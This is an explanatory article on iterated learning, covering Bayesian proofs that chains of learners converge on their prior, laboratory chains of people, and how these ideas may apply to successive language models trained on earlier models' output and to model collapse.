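# Iterated learning and successive generations of language models: do chains of models drift toward their own priors?

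## What is iterated learning, and how can language models form a chain?

Iterated learning is the process in which each learner learns from data that an earlier learner produced and then produces data for the next. The standard example is a child's first language. A child infers the language from her parents' speech and years later talks to children of her own, who learn from her in the same way. Each learner hears only a sample of the language, never a finished grammar or a complete list of sentences, and has to reconstruct the rest, so changes can enter at every step and pass on to later learners. The sequence of learners is called a chain, and a learner's place in it is a generation. Generation 0 supplies the data for the first learner.

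Researchers have studied such chains with computer simulations, mathematics and laboratory experiments on people. According to the entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, their main finding is that chains converge on systems that reflect the learners' biases, so whatever is easy to learn spreads. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun to form chains too, because developers now train new models partly on text that older models wrote. If the finding carries over, later models might drift towards the biases of their predecessors, in their values as well as their prose. Whether it carries over depends on how closely training a language model resembles a child learning from her parents.

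### The puzzle of structure in language

The method of passing material along a chain is older than the term "iterated learning". In work published in 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett investigated how memory distorts things by asking people to study a picture or a story and reproduce it from memory, then giving each reproduction to the next person to study. In the late 1990s Simon Kirby, a cognitive scientist at the University of Edinburgh, and other researchers on the evolution of language returned to chains to study where the structure of language comes from.

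They were most interested in compositionality, where the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, gives the example of "cyan pentagon", a phrase that never occurs in Google's huge collection of indexed books but that anyone who knows both words can understand. The alarm calls of vervet monkeys, by contrast, form a list in which each call's meaning is independent of the others.

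One explanation for compositional language is biological. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky had pointed out that children master a grammar from few and faulty examples, an observation known as the poverty of the stimulus, and had concluded that much of the grammar must be innate. Natural selection could then have favoured people with a capacity for compositional language, since they communicated better. Kirby suspected that transmission from learner to learner might produce much of this compositional structure without any contribution from genes.

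Kirby (2001) tested the idea with simulated speakers in *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*. His model had no biological evolution, and success at communicating had no effect on what happened next. The first generation's language was an unstructured set of pairings between meanings and strings of characters. After many rounds of learning and production, the language had become fully compositional. When Kirby made some meanings much more frequent than others and gave speakers a preference for short strings, the language also kept some stable irregular forms, much as English has kept "went".

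The explanation lies in the bottleneck, the limited amount of data that passes from one generation to the next. Suppose a language has to name a hundred things, ten shapes in each of ten colours. If every coloured shape has its own unrelated name, a learner must hear all hundred names, and any name she misses drops out of the chain. If one word gives the colour and another the shape, there are only twenty words to learn, and as few as ten phrases can contain them all. Smith, Kirby and Brighton turned this reasoning into a calculation in *Iterated Learning* (2003), defining the stability of a language as the proportion of its pairings of meaning and signal that survive into the next learner's version. They compared wholly compositional languages with languages that had no structure. Compositional languages were more stable when learners heard only part of the language and when the meanings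 had several features to combine. This advantage disappeared when learners heard everything.

In simulations by Kirby's colleague Henry Brighton, early grammars in the chain were large and complicated yet could not express every meaning, while late grammars were compact and could express them all. Up to some limit, a tighter bottleneck made this change faster. In these models, poverty of the stimulus caused the structure, though it had looked like a difficulty for the learner.

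Kirby raises the objection that the programmers may have built compositionality into the learning algorithms. Smith, Kirby and Brighton did assume a learner that generalises as well as possible, so that once it has seen "cyan" and "pentagon" in separate phrases, it can combine them unaided. Kirby replied that the size of the bottleneck affects the outcome, so the chain does more than display the learner's built-in preferences. He added that very different kinds of learning program, from neural networks to systems of explicit rules, had produced similar results. But he conceded that nobody could say exactly what assumptions a given neural network makes. The same uncertainty applies to chains of language models, which are also neural networks.

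### Prior and posterior

Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish addressed the objection in 2007 by describing learners whose assumptions are fully explicit. Their learner has a set of hypotheses, such as possible grammars. Before seeing any data, she assigns each hypothesis a probability, and these probabilities are her prior. After taking the data into account, she has a new set of probabilities, her posterior. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, determines the posterior from the prior and the data.

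An invented example shows how the two relate to the bottleneck. A learner considers two hypotheses about plurals in a new language. Either every noun takes the ending -a, or each noun is equally likely to take -a or -o. She expects variety, so she gives the first hypothesis a prior probability of only 10 per cent. Then she hears a single plural, which ends in -a, and her posterior for the uniform rule rises to about 18 per cent. If she had instead heard ten different plurals, all ending in -a, her posterior would have been about 99 per cent, because the second hypothesis gives that result a chance of only about one in a thousand. Her final beliefs therefore stay close to her prior when the bottleneck is narrow and depend mostly on the data when it is wide.

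The effect on one learner can build up along a chain, because each learner speaks according to her own conclusion and the next learner hears only her. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, explain that, under certain assumptions about how learners choose a hypothesis, a long enough chain reproduces the prior, whatever language it began with.

A learner's prior need not be inborn. Kirby and colleagues use the term to cover dispositions that are "innate or acquired", and nearly all of a language model's dispositions would be acquired, because the model starts from random numbers.

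### Where an earlier model's output enters

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It writes by drawing a word from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts, usually in three stages.

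In pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text but has no settled manner of answering questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of example conversations that show the answers it should give. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces answers, a person or a program rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more probable. The first well-known chatbots depended on people at every stage. Cosmos' *Training AI models on machine generated data leads to model collapse* describes ChatGPT and Google's Bard as products of mostly human text from the internet, with further human input during fine-tuning.

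Text from earlier models can now enter training at each of these stages. In pretraining, this happens largely by accident. Science News' *turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* reports that AI tools are flooding the internet with synthetic text, which developers use to train later generations of the same tools. A model trained this way learns from many mostly anonymous sources, including human writers, rather than from a single predecessor as in a simple chain.

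Distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, fits iterated learning much better. The developer asks the teacher many questions and fine-tunes the student on the answers. The bottleneck is this set of questions and answers, and the developer controls its size. Some forms of distillation widen the bottleneck by giving the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, whereas ordinary text shows only the word the teacher sampled.

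Teacher and student can also be the same model. The developer has it write several solutions to each problem, keeps those that pass a check, such as having the correct final answer, and fine-tunes it on them. This resembles iterated learning, but the check is a form of selection, which the basic account of parent and child does not include. Selection here means any step that keeps some outputs or models and discards others.

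AI feedback is used in the reinforcement-learning stage, where an existing model rates the answers of the model in training. The later model learns from the earlier one's judgements and may never see a sentence the earlier one wrote. Strictly speaking, this falls outside the original definition of iterated learning, because Smith and colleagues used "observation" to mean learning from another's behaviour, in contrast to reinforcement learning. A grader's preferences can still shape a later model, but mathematical results about learners who infer a language from examples do not apply here without further argument.

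Any of these routes, used once, gives a single link. A chain needs the student to become a teacher in its turn.

### Restarted and continued chains

A chain of language models can pass on only text from one generation to the next, or it can pass on the trained weights as well. In a restarted chain, every generation begins from the same base model. An experimenter fine-tunes one copy of it on the starting data, has that copy write new text, and fine-tunes a fresh copy on the new text. In a continued chain, the experimenter keeps training the previous generation's weights, so generation 5 receives the text that generation 4 wrote and whatever effects of earlier training remain in the weights.

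Human families are restarted chains, because a daughter hears her mother's sentences but does not inherit the changes that decades of talking have made to her mother's brain. The standard models of iterated learning have the same form, since most of them assume that all learners bring the same biases to the task, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A restarted chain of language models satisfies that assumption almost by construction.

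In a continued chain, each generation starts with the expectations that the previous one ended up with, so the prior changes as the chain goes on, and there may be no fixed point for the chain to approach. A continued chain can also pass on a trait (a measurable disposition such as a preference) that doesn't show up at all in the text a model writes for its successor. The trait can persist in the weights until later training removes it, whereas in a restarted chain it ends with that model.

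Commercial developers use both kinds of chain. A company that pretrains a new model from random weights passes on only data, and it usually also changes the network's design and the rest of the training text, so successive generations usually do not share a base model. A company that updates an existing model passes on its weights. An experiment on one kind of chain is therefore weak evidence about the other.

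### Collapse as cultural transmission

Model collapse is the loss of rare content and diversity when each model in a chain trains on data written by earlier models. The least common material in the original data disappears first, and the output of later models can end up bearing little resemblance to that data.

The term "model collapse" reached a wide public in July 2024, when the Oxford computer scientist Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published a paper on the effect in *Nature*. On 19 September, the journal printed a one-page letter by Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby, Shangmin Guo and Thomas Griffiths. Smith, Kirby and Griffiths had reviewed the work on iterated learning in 2014. Library databases list the letter under two titles. *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse* (Smith, Kirby and colleagues, 2024) treats a model that learns from another model's text as a case of cultural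 transmission, and uses what researchers know about such transmission to help explain the loss. *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024) goes further and suggests a remedy, though a one-page letter has little room to test it.

Later papers explore the connection at greater length. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory of iterated learning to language models and suggests that it could help developers predict and steer how models change. Shangmin Guo worked on both that paper and the letter. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), by a different Guo, starts from human language, where each generation amplifies its learners' biases and unpredictable variation gradually disappears.

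Researchers in the two fields judge a similar process very differently. In the simulations of the 1990s and 2000s, a language that lost its arbitrary exceptions became learnable and more expressive, and linguists saw this as the emergence of structure. In a language model, the rare material may consist of facts, minority opinions or unusual turns of phrase, which no general rule can restore. Human languages also have a protection that a bare chain of models lacks, because people use them to communicate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists this pressure among the reasons why natural languages stay expressive as well as easy to learn.

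The cultural reading also adds a second possible cause of collapse. Rare items can vanish because a finite sample tends to miss them, but they can also vanish because the learner did not expect them and discounted the few examples it saw. More data per generation directly reduces the first effect. It reliably reduces the second only within a single generation, and whether it changes where a long chain ends up depends on how the learners choose hypotheses from their posteriors.

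## Why do chains of Bayesian learners settle on their prior, and when do they not?

The starting data enters a chain only once, but every learner brings a prior. In *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents* (2007), Griffiths and Kalish proved that for one kind of Bayesian learner, the influence of the starting data fades until only the prior remains. Their short proof depends on strict conditions, and later researchers found that ordinary changes to the learners, or to who learns from whom, change where the chain settles.

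### Two languages

Let h stand for a hypothesis, such as a language, and d for the data that a learner receives. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of the hypothesis:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability that a speaker of h would produce the data d. P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Dividing by P(d) makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

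Suppose there are only two languages, A and B, and two types of utterance, a and b. Speakers of A produce a 90 per cent of the time and b otherwise, and speakers of B do the reverse. Every learner gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2. A learner who hears a single a multiplies 0.9 by 0.8 to get 0.72 for language A, and 0.1 by 0.2 to get 0.02 for language B, so her posterior for A is 0.72 / 0.74, or 97 per cent. If she hears a single b instead, her posterior for A is 0.08 / 0.26, or 31 per cent.

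Griffiths and Kalish suggest treating a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a language, rather than as a belief she consciously holds. If her prior for A is 0.8, hearing one b is enough to make B the more probable language, but if it is 0.95, she would need to hear two. The prior includes everything that makes one hypothesis easier to reach than another, including limited memory, experience from other domains and the biases of a general-purpose learning method.

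Bayes' rule gives the learner a probability for each language, but she still has to choose one to speak. Griffiths and Kalish first considered a sampler, a learner who draws a hypothesis at random from her posterior. A sampler who has heard a "b" adopts language A 31 per cent of the time and language B otherwise.

### The proof

Since each learner hears only the previous one, the chain of hypotheses is a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities for the next state depend on the present state and on nothing earlier. Write Q(h' | h) for the probability that a learner adopts h' when her teacher spoke h. To find it, one takes every set of data the teacher might produce and multiplies its probability by the probability that the learner would respond to it by choosing h':

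Q(h' | h) = Σ_d P(h' | d) P(d | h)

The symbol Σ_d means "sum over all possible data". In the example, someone who learns from an A speaker learns A with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308, which is about 0.906. Someone who learns from a B speaker learns A with probability 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, which is about 0.374.

A stationary distribution is a set of long-run frequencies that one more generation leaves unchanged. To show that the prior is stationary, suppose that the teacher's hypothesis already has the probabilities of the prior, and work out the probability that the learner adopts h':

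Σ_h Q(h' | h) P(h) = Σ_d P(h' | d) Σ_h P(d | h) P(h)

= Σ_d P(h' | d) P(d)

= Σ_d P(d | h') P(h')

= P(h')

The first line substitutes the definition of Q and changes the order of the sums. The inner sum is then P(d) by definition, which gives the second line. Bayes' rule turns P(h' | d) P(d) into P(d | h') P(h'), which gives the third. The last line follows because the probabilities of all the data a speaker of h' might produce add up to one. In the example, 0.8 × 0.906 + 0.2 × 0.374 is 0.8 again, up to rounding.

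The result does not depend on how much data passes between generations or on what the languages are like. But the calculation shows only that a chain that has reached the prior stays there. To reach the prior from any starting point, the chain must also be able to get from every hypothesis to every other in some number of generations, and it must not run in a fixed cycle. Both conditions hold in the example because speakers of either language sometimes produce the other's typical utterance. If they never made errors, nobody who learned from a speaker of B could arrive at A, and the chain would keep its first language forever. A hypothesis with a prior of exactly zero can also never be reached, whatever the data.

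The proof further requires that every learner has the same prior, as in a restarted chain.

When a chain settles on its prior, the probability of each language approaches its prior probability, but the chain itself keeps switching between languages. In the example, it stays with A for about eleven generations on average, switches to B for about three, and switches back. If a thousand independent chains have run for long enough, about 800 will be speaking A at any moment. If the prior gives a rare language a probability of 1 per cent, about ten chains in a thousand will be speaking it, however the chains began.

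The utterances settle down too, with 74 per cent of type a in the long run, the share one would get by drawing speakers directly from the prior. Griffiths and Kalish point out that this second result does not require learners to commit to one language. The distribution of data is unchanged if each learner instead weighs both languages by their posterior probabilities every time she produces data for the next generation.

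The theorem also follows from Gibbs sampling, a method statisticians already used to draw samples from a complicated joint distribution over two or more quantities. With two quantities, the statistician fixes one, draws the other from its probabilities given the first, then fixes that one and redraws the first. After enough rounds, the pairs behave like samples from the joint distribution, whatever the starting values. A chain of learners who sample their hypotheses follows the same procedure. Each learner draws a hypothesis given the data, then draws new data given the hypothesis, and both steps use the joint distribution the learners assume, P(d | h) P(h). The hypotheses in that distribution follow the learners' prior, so the chain settles on the prior. Griffiths and Kalish could therefore apply known results about Gibbs sampling, including that the distance to the target distribution shrinks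 geometrically, by some constant proportion in each round.

### How quickly the starting data disappears

With two languages the proportion is easy to calculate. In each generation the chain's distance from the prior is multiplied by

1 − Q(A | B) − Q(B | A)

which in the example is 1 − 0.374 − 0.094, or 0.53. The half-life, the time in which half of the remaining distance disappears, is 1.1 generations. If the first speaker uses B, the probability that her learner speaks A is 37 per cent. It is 57 per cent one generation later and 77 per cent by the fifth. After ten generations it differs from 80 per cent by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

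If each learner hears three utterances instead of one, it identifies the teacher's language much more reliably, so the language changes less often between generations. The factor rises to 0.87 and the half-life to 4.9 generations, and a chain that began with B has only a 61 per cent chance of speaking A after ten generations. With ten utterances per generation, the half-life is about 290 generations. The chance of speaking A would still approach 80 per cent eventually, but a chain of ten or twenty learners would appear to preserve its starting language almost perfectly.

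For samplers, then, the width of the bottleneck affects how quickly the chain converges, but the chain still ends up at the prior. If a short chain stays close to its starting data, an observer can't tell from the chain alone whether the bottleneck was wide, the starting point happened to agree with the prior, or the theorem doesn't apply to the learners.

Real languages involve many choices. According to an abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein found in 2009 that when a language consists of n yes-or-no settings, the number of generations needed for convergence grows no faster than n log n, up to a constant multiplier. A hundred such settings allow 2^100 different languages, while n log n is only about 460. So a chain can lose the influence of its starting language without visiting every possible language. The multiplier can still be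 large, as the example with ten utterances suggests.

### Learners who choose the most probable hypothesis

The theorem seemed to support the objection that Kirby had raised against his own simulations. If it held for his learners, the bottleneck would not affect where a chain ends. But in many of those earlier simulations, the learners picked the single best hypothesis instead of sampling, and Griffiths and Kalish found that such learners behave quite differently.

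A maximiser always adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. In the example, with one utterance and a prior of 0.8, a maximiser who hears b always adopts B, because its posterior probability is 69 per cent. If she hears a, she adopts A, so she always copies what she heard. One utterance in ten misleads her, equally often for both languages, so in the long run learners in the chain speak A half the time and B half the time, and the prior of 0.8 has no effect on that split.

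If the prior for A is raised to 0.95, a single b no longer outweighs it, since A still has a posterior of 68 per cent. Every learner, from the first onwards, therefore adopts A regardless of what she hears.

The table shows the long-run share of generations that speak A, for several priors and bottlenecks. The languages work as before.

| Prior for A | Samplers, any number of utterances | Maximisers, 1 utterance | Maximisers, 2 utterances | Maximisers, 3 utterances |
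|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | 100% | 95% | 99.6% |

In the column for two utterances, a learner who hears one a and one b has balanced evidence, so even a 51 to 49 preference for A decides the matter. The learner of a B speaker keeps B only if she hears two b's, which happens 81 per cent of the time, and switches to A the other 19 per cent. The learner of an A speaker switches to B only if she hears two b's, which happens 1 per cent of the time. The chain is therefore 19 times as likely to switch from B to A as from A to B, and in the long run 95 per cent of its speakers use A.

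Any prior for A between one half and almost 99 per cent gives the same 95 per cent, so an observer who knew only how often chains spoke A could not tell a slight preference from near certainty. The jump between odd and even numbers of utterances is specific to this very symmetrical example. In other cases too, a maximiser's prior has no effect when the evidence is clear and determines the choice when the evidence is close.

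Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, used this behaviour to argue about the evolution of the genes behind innate biases. They showed that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong universals, meaning features that all or nearly all languages share. If weak and strong innate biases lead to the same languages, people with the strong bias gain nothing from it, so natural selection does not maintain it. The paper describes the strength of a bias as "shielded from natural selection", so the genes responsible are free to drift. According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, a later review, if this argument is right, the strength of a constraint in the mind may be unrelated to how strongly the world's languages show it, and a feature found in nearly every language need not reflect a strong constraint.

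Griffiths and Kalish tested both kinds of learner on a problem closer to Kirby's, with four meanings and four utterances, each made up of two parts. Four of the possible languages were compositional, and another 256 were arbitrary pairings. The researchers varied the total prior probability of the compositional languages and the number of utterances each learner heard, from one to ten.

As the theorem predicts, compositional languages were frequent among samplers when their combined prior was 50 per cent and rare when it was 1 per cent, and the number of utterances did not change their long-run share. Among maximisers with the 50 per cent prior, only compositional languages appeared in the chain when learners heard one or two utterances. Arbitrary languages became possible at three utterances and appeared more often at ten, though only for short stretches. This is the bottleneck effect from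 the earlier simulations, and it depends on learners maximising.

When the compositional languages had a combined prior of 1 per cent, maximisers never chose one. Each compositional language was identical to one of the 256 "arbitrary" languages, and the arbitrary version now had a slightly higher prior. Data could not distinguish the two, so maximisers always chose the arbitrary version. Maximising magnifies whichever bias the learners have, including a bias against compositional structure.

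The chain of maximisers, like the chain of samplers, matches a procedure from statistics, in this case a variant of expectation-maximisation (EM). Researchers use EM to fit a model when some of the information is missing. For example, they may have a map of points that fall into two clusters but not know which point belongs to which. They guess the clusters' positions, work out how probable each assignment of points is under that guess, move the clusters to the positions that best suit those assignments, and repeat. A variant called stochastic EM draws one set of assignments at random instead of weighing all of them.

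In a chain of maximisers, the utterances take the place of the missing assignments. A speaker generates them at random from her current hypothesis, and the next learner picks the hypothesis that is most probable given those utterances and the prior. The map-reader also has the points themselves, which stay fixed and constrain her estimates. The chain has no such observations, so only the prior draws it toward particular hypotheses. Griffiths and Kalish inferred that the chain should spend its time near the hypothesis with the highest prior, and that it should spread more widely the more often hypotheses change between generations.

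This is a rough guide. They noted that statisticians had no exact results for stochastic EM when the hypotheses form a discrete set, and the even split in the first example shows that the hypothesis with the highest prior may gain no advantage. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, also found an even split, using three hypotheses with a prior of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Their maximisers who received one item of data ended up with each hypothesis a third of the time. With two items, the shares were 83, 15 and 3 per cent.

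Whether people sample or maximise is an empirical question. Griffiths and Kalish leaned towards sampling, because people in many laboratory tasks choose options in proportion to how probable they are, but they acknowledged that nobody had studied this in depth for language learning. They also mentioned that gradient descent, which trains neural networks, can be interpreted as a form of maximising, though how well sampling or maximising describes a language model is a separate question.

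### More than one teacher

A chain with one learner per generation represents a community poorly, but Griffiths and Kalish showed that one kind of community also converges to the prior. If a very large population replaces its members gradually, and each newcomer learns from one randomly chosen person, the share of people who speak each language converges to that language's prior probability. In the single-learner chain, the same probability is the chance that a particular learner speaks the language. Griffiths and Kalish assumed that speakers of every language are equally successful at passing it on, and warned that selection in favour of some languages could easily break the link to the prior.

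Few children learn from only one person. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, kept the very large population and the samplers but let each utterance a learner hears come from a different person. In his model, the prior favoured one language by 60 to 40, learners heard three utterances, and speakers made errors 5 per cent of the time.

Instead of settling at 60 to 40, the population now came to speak one language almost exclusively. The favoured language took over if it started with more than about 45 per cent of the speakers, and otherwise the other language did. The outcome therefore depended on the starting point, which it does not do under the theorem.

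This happens because Smith's learners had to explain everything they heard with one language, even when it came from speakers of both. Suppose a learner in the two-language example hears two a's and one b from different people. If she assumes that one language produced all three, either the b is a slip or both a's are, and two slips are much less likely than one. The evidence then favours A by nine to one, although a's outnumber b's by only two to one. It might be more sensible to conclude that both languages are in use and A is rather more common. Because she favours the majority more strongly than its size warrants, the majority is a little bigger in the next generation, which strengthens the effect in the generation after that.

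In the two-language example, with a prior of 0.8 on A and each learner hearing three utterances from three randomly chosen people, the share of A speakers settles at about 96 per cent from any starting point. This preference for A is strong enough to prevent B from taking over, but the population still doesn't match the prior, since the final share is well above 80 per cent.

More data made the effect stronger. When both languages began with equal numbers of speakers and the prior was 60 per cent, the favoured language ended with 82 per cent of the population if learners heard two utterances, 98 per cent if they heard three and 99.8 per cent if they heard five. With one utterance it ended at 60 per cent, because one utterance can come from only one teacher. The strength of the prior hardly mattered once learners heard three or more utterances, and a preference of 51 per cent led to nearly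 the same result as one of 90 per cent. Two teachers were enough for the favoured language to take over, given enough utterances from each. By contrast, the maximisers that Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths studied exaggerated the prior more when they had less data.

Smith then repeated the exercise with 27 languages that differed in how regularly they expressed three meanings. According to his summary of earlier work, a single chain of maximisers may exaggerate the differences in prior probability between languages, but those with higher priors still end up more common. In his populations, some languages with a high or middling prior could become rarer than languages with the lowest prior, because one of the highly regular languages had crowded out its rivals. He concluded that it is unsafe to infer learners' biases from the languages a population speaks, and that results from laboratory chains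 may not carry over to larger groups.

Ferdinand and Zuidema independently reached a similar result with much smaller groups. They put two or more samplers in each generation and gave the samplers' pooled output to every learner in the next. Two samplers were enough to move the end point away from the prior. The gap grew with group size and was largest when the hypotheses made sharply different predictions. Groups of maximisers behaved almost exactly like a single maximiser with more data, since they all saw the same pool and nearly always made the same choice.

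They trace this to one step in the proof. Turning P(h' | d) P(d) into P(d | h') P(h') requires that learners know the probabilities with which their data was produced. If two speakers with different languages contribute to the same pool, the pooled data follows a mixture that is not among the hypotheses the learners consider, so they apply Bayes' rule correctly but with a wrong model of how the data was produced.

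This suggests that several teachers do no harm if learners allow for them. In *Iterated Learning of Multiple Languages from Multiple Teachers*, Burkett and Griffiths (2010) let learners acquire more than one language from several teachers. They found that the effect of the prior seen in simple chains returned, provided that learners expected strongly enough that several languages were in use. A later master's thesis, listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, replaced some of the model's less realistic assumptions and found that the setting that controls this expectation still affected the outcome. Its simulations in which learners worked out the setting for themselves were inconclusive.

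So whether the theorem holds with several teachers depends on what the learners assume about them. A community of samplers who assume everyone speaks the same language will drift towards uniformity, while samplers who expect variety can keep it in the proportions their prior gives.

### Teachers who are more or less reliable than they seem

Learners can also misjudge how often a single teacher makes errors. In the two-language example, they believe that one utterance in ten doesn't fit the speaker's language. Suppose the true figure is three in ten, and each learner still hears one utterance from one teacher. Samplers with a prior of 0.8 for A then end up speaking A only 69 per cent of the time, because they treat the frequent errors of A speakers as good evidence for B and abandon A too readily.

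Suppose instead that speakers are more consistent than learners think, and only one utterance in a hundred is a slip. Speakers of A almost always pass on their language. But a learner who hears a b from a B speaker still allows for a slip, and returns to A 31 per cent of the time. The chain ends at A 90 per cent of the time, so the prior looks stronger than it is. Both errors move the end point by about ten percentage points without changing the prior.

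Ferdinand and Zuidema used cases like these to argue that chains converge exactly to the prior only if learners have perfect knowledge of the possible sources of their data, carry out the Bayesian calculation perfectly and then sample from the result. They suggested that human language learning falls short of at least one of these requirements, and they called convergence "rather the exception than the rule". Their point about exact convergence is hard to dispute. It does less damage to the weaker claim that learners' biases shape the outcome, since the end point in the examples above still leans towards A, but even this claim fails for the one-utterance maximisers.

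### Learners with different priors

The proof also breaks down if the learners in a chain have different priors. The natural guess is that the chain then settles on the average of those priors. Ferdinand and Zuidema found this in their pooled groups of samplers, where a mixed group ended at the average of the distributions that the corresponding uniform groups reached. Mixed groups of maximisers did not end at the average, and their end point depended on the details of all the hypotheses and priors.

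The average prior also fails to predict where a chain of samplers settles when learners with different priors learn one after another. In the example with two languages and one utterance per generation, suppose each new learner is equally likely to give A a prior of 0.8 or 0.01. The average prior for A is about 40 per cent, but the chain's long-run probability of being in A is 27 per cent.

An extremist's prior influences the chain more than a moderate's because she keeps less of what came before. After a moderate has learned, 53 per cent of the difference between having had an A teacher and having had a B teacher remains, compared with less than 7 per cent after an extremist has learned. With two languages, each learner's prior counts exactly in proportion to the share of that difference she erases, which here is 0.47 for the moderate and 0.93 for the extremist.

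More data does not help, because it restrains moderates even more than extremists. With ten utterances per generation, both kinds of learner copy their teachers nearly all the time, and change becomes very slow. But in the rare cases when the evidence is unclear, extremists almost always choose B, and learners in the chain eventually speak A only 18 per cent of the time.

Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) studied this effect in mixed populations in *When extremists win*. When learners in a chain have different priors, the long-run frequencies may match neither any one learner's prior nor the average, and a minority with strong priors can have far more influence than its size would suggest. Anyone who inferred a shared prior from the end of such a chain could therefore attribute to everyone a prior that nobody held.

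## What happens in chains of people?

Bartlett concluded from his chains that people reshape stories and pictures to fit what they already expect. He could not check this, because changes in a story are hard to measure and he had no independent evidence of what his participants expected. A proper test of the Bayesian prediction needs measurable material and, ideally, a bias that researchers know about before the chain begins.

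### Learning a straight line

Kalish, Griffiths and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky published a test of this kind in 2007. Their 288 participants, all psychology students in Louisiana, formed 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a blue bar on a screen and used a slider to set the height that she thought went with the bar's width. A yellow bar then showed her the correct height. After 50 trials, she did 50 more without the yellow bar, half of them with widths she had not seen before. Her answers in the second set became the correct heights for the next student. The students did not know that their answers would train anyone.

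Only the first student in each chain learned a relation that the experimenters had chosen. In eight chains the height rose in step with the width, and in eight it fell as the width increased. Another eight started with a U-shaped curve, and the last eight with random pairings of width and height. Earlier experiments had indicated that people find a rising straight line the most natural relation. Their first guesses tend to follow one, and they need less training to learn it than any other relation.

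Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line, including most of those that began with random pairings. Three ended on a falling line, and one had not settled after nine generations. Eleven chains produced a falling line at some point, and three of those had not started with one. People therefore seem to give the falling line some prior probability, though much less than they give the rising one.

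Two of the eight chains that began with a falling line still had it at the end, while one of the other 24 chains ended with a falling line. Nine generations may not have completely erased the starting data, though the numbers are too small to be sure. The experimenters said they would need far more data to confirm that the chains had reached their stationary distribution.

### A language for aliens

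Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, passed an entire small language down a chain, which gave participants more to learn than the slope and height of a line. They told participants that they would learn an alien language of written words for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle that was black, blue or red and that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The starting language gave every picture its own random string of two to four syllables.

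Each participant studied the words for 14 of the pictures and then typed a word for each of the 27. Her answers became the language for the next participant, who saw a new random selection of 14. The experimenters ran four chains of ten people. They measured error by counting the letters they would have to change to turn each word into the previous participant's word for the same picture, on a scale from 0 for identical words to 1 for completely different ones.

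Between the first and last generations, the average error fell by 0.748. Towards the end of some chains, participants gave the correct word for all 27 pictures, although they had never seen the words for 13 of them. They could do this because the languages had lost most of their distinct words. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was called *tuge* and everything that spiralled was called *poi*, while bouncing objects had a different word for each shape. These five words covered all 27 pictures, and a learner could work out the whole system from about half of the pictures.

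Colour distinctions disappeared from all four languages. At least one participant took the ambiguity to be a feature of how the aliens see the world, remarking afterwards that "color is not important to these aliens". Kirby and colleagues suggest that the languages may have kept the distinctions people most expect words to make, since earlier research had found that learners expect new words to refer to shapes more than to colours.

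A language with two to five words is of little use for telling pictures apart. In a second experiment, with 40 new participants, the researchers added a filter. Whenever one word stood for several pictures in the training set, they kept one of those pictures at random and removed the rest before the next participant saw the set. A participant could still produce an ambiguous language, but could not pass the ambiguity directly to the next participant.

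The table gives the number of different words in each language.

| Chain | Start | Generation 2 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, chain 1 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| No filter, chain 2 | 27 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| No filter, chain 3 | 27 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| No filter, chain 4 | 27 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Filter, chain 1 | 27 | 22 | 21 | 16 |
| Filter, chain 2 | 27 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Filter, chain 3 | 27 | 16 | 17 | 12 |
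| Filter, chain 4 | 27 | 19 | 17 | 23 |

With the filter, error fell by 0.427, a smaller improvement, but the languages kept many more words and developed a different structure. By the ninth generation of one chain, each word had three parts, for colour, shape and movement, except *renana*, the word for a bouncing red circle. No chain ended with a separate word for every picture, so people kept producing ambiguous words, which the filter removed.

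The filter is a form of selection, and it changed where the chains ended even though participants had the same task and came from the same kind of student population. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that learners receive their teacher's output unaltered. Kirby and colleagues argue that participants were not just imposing the patterns of their native language, because then the chains without the filter should not have become so ambiguous while the filtered ones developed words with meaningful parts.

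### Languages that people have to use

The filter stood in for a pressure that exists outside the laboratory, where people who say ambiguous things often fail to make themselves understood. In 2015 Kirby, Monica Tamariz, Cornish and Smith replaced it with real communication. When people in a chain only had to learn the language, it became simple but of little use. The need to communicate did not produce structure by itself either. Structured languages emerged when people had to both learn the language and communicate with it.

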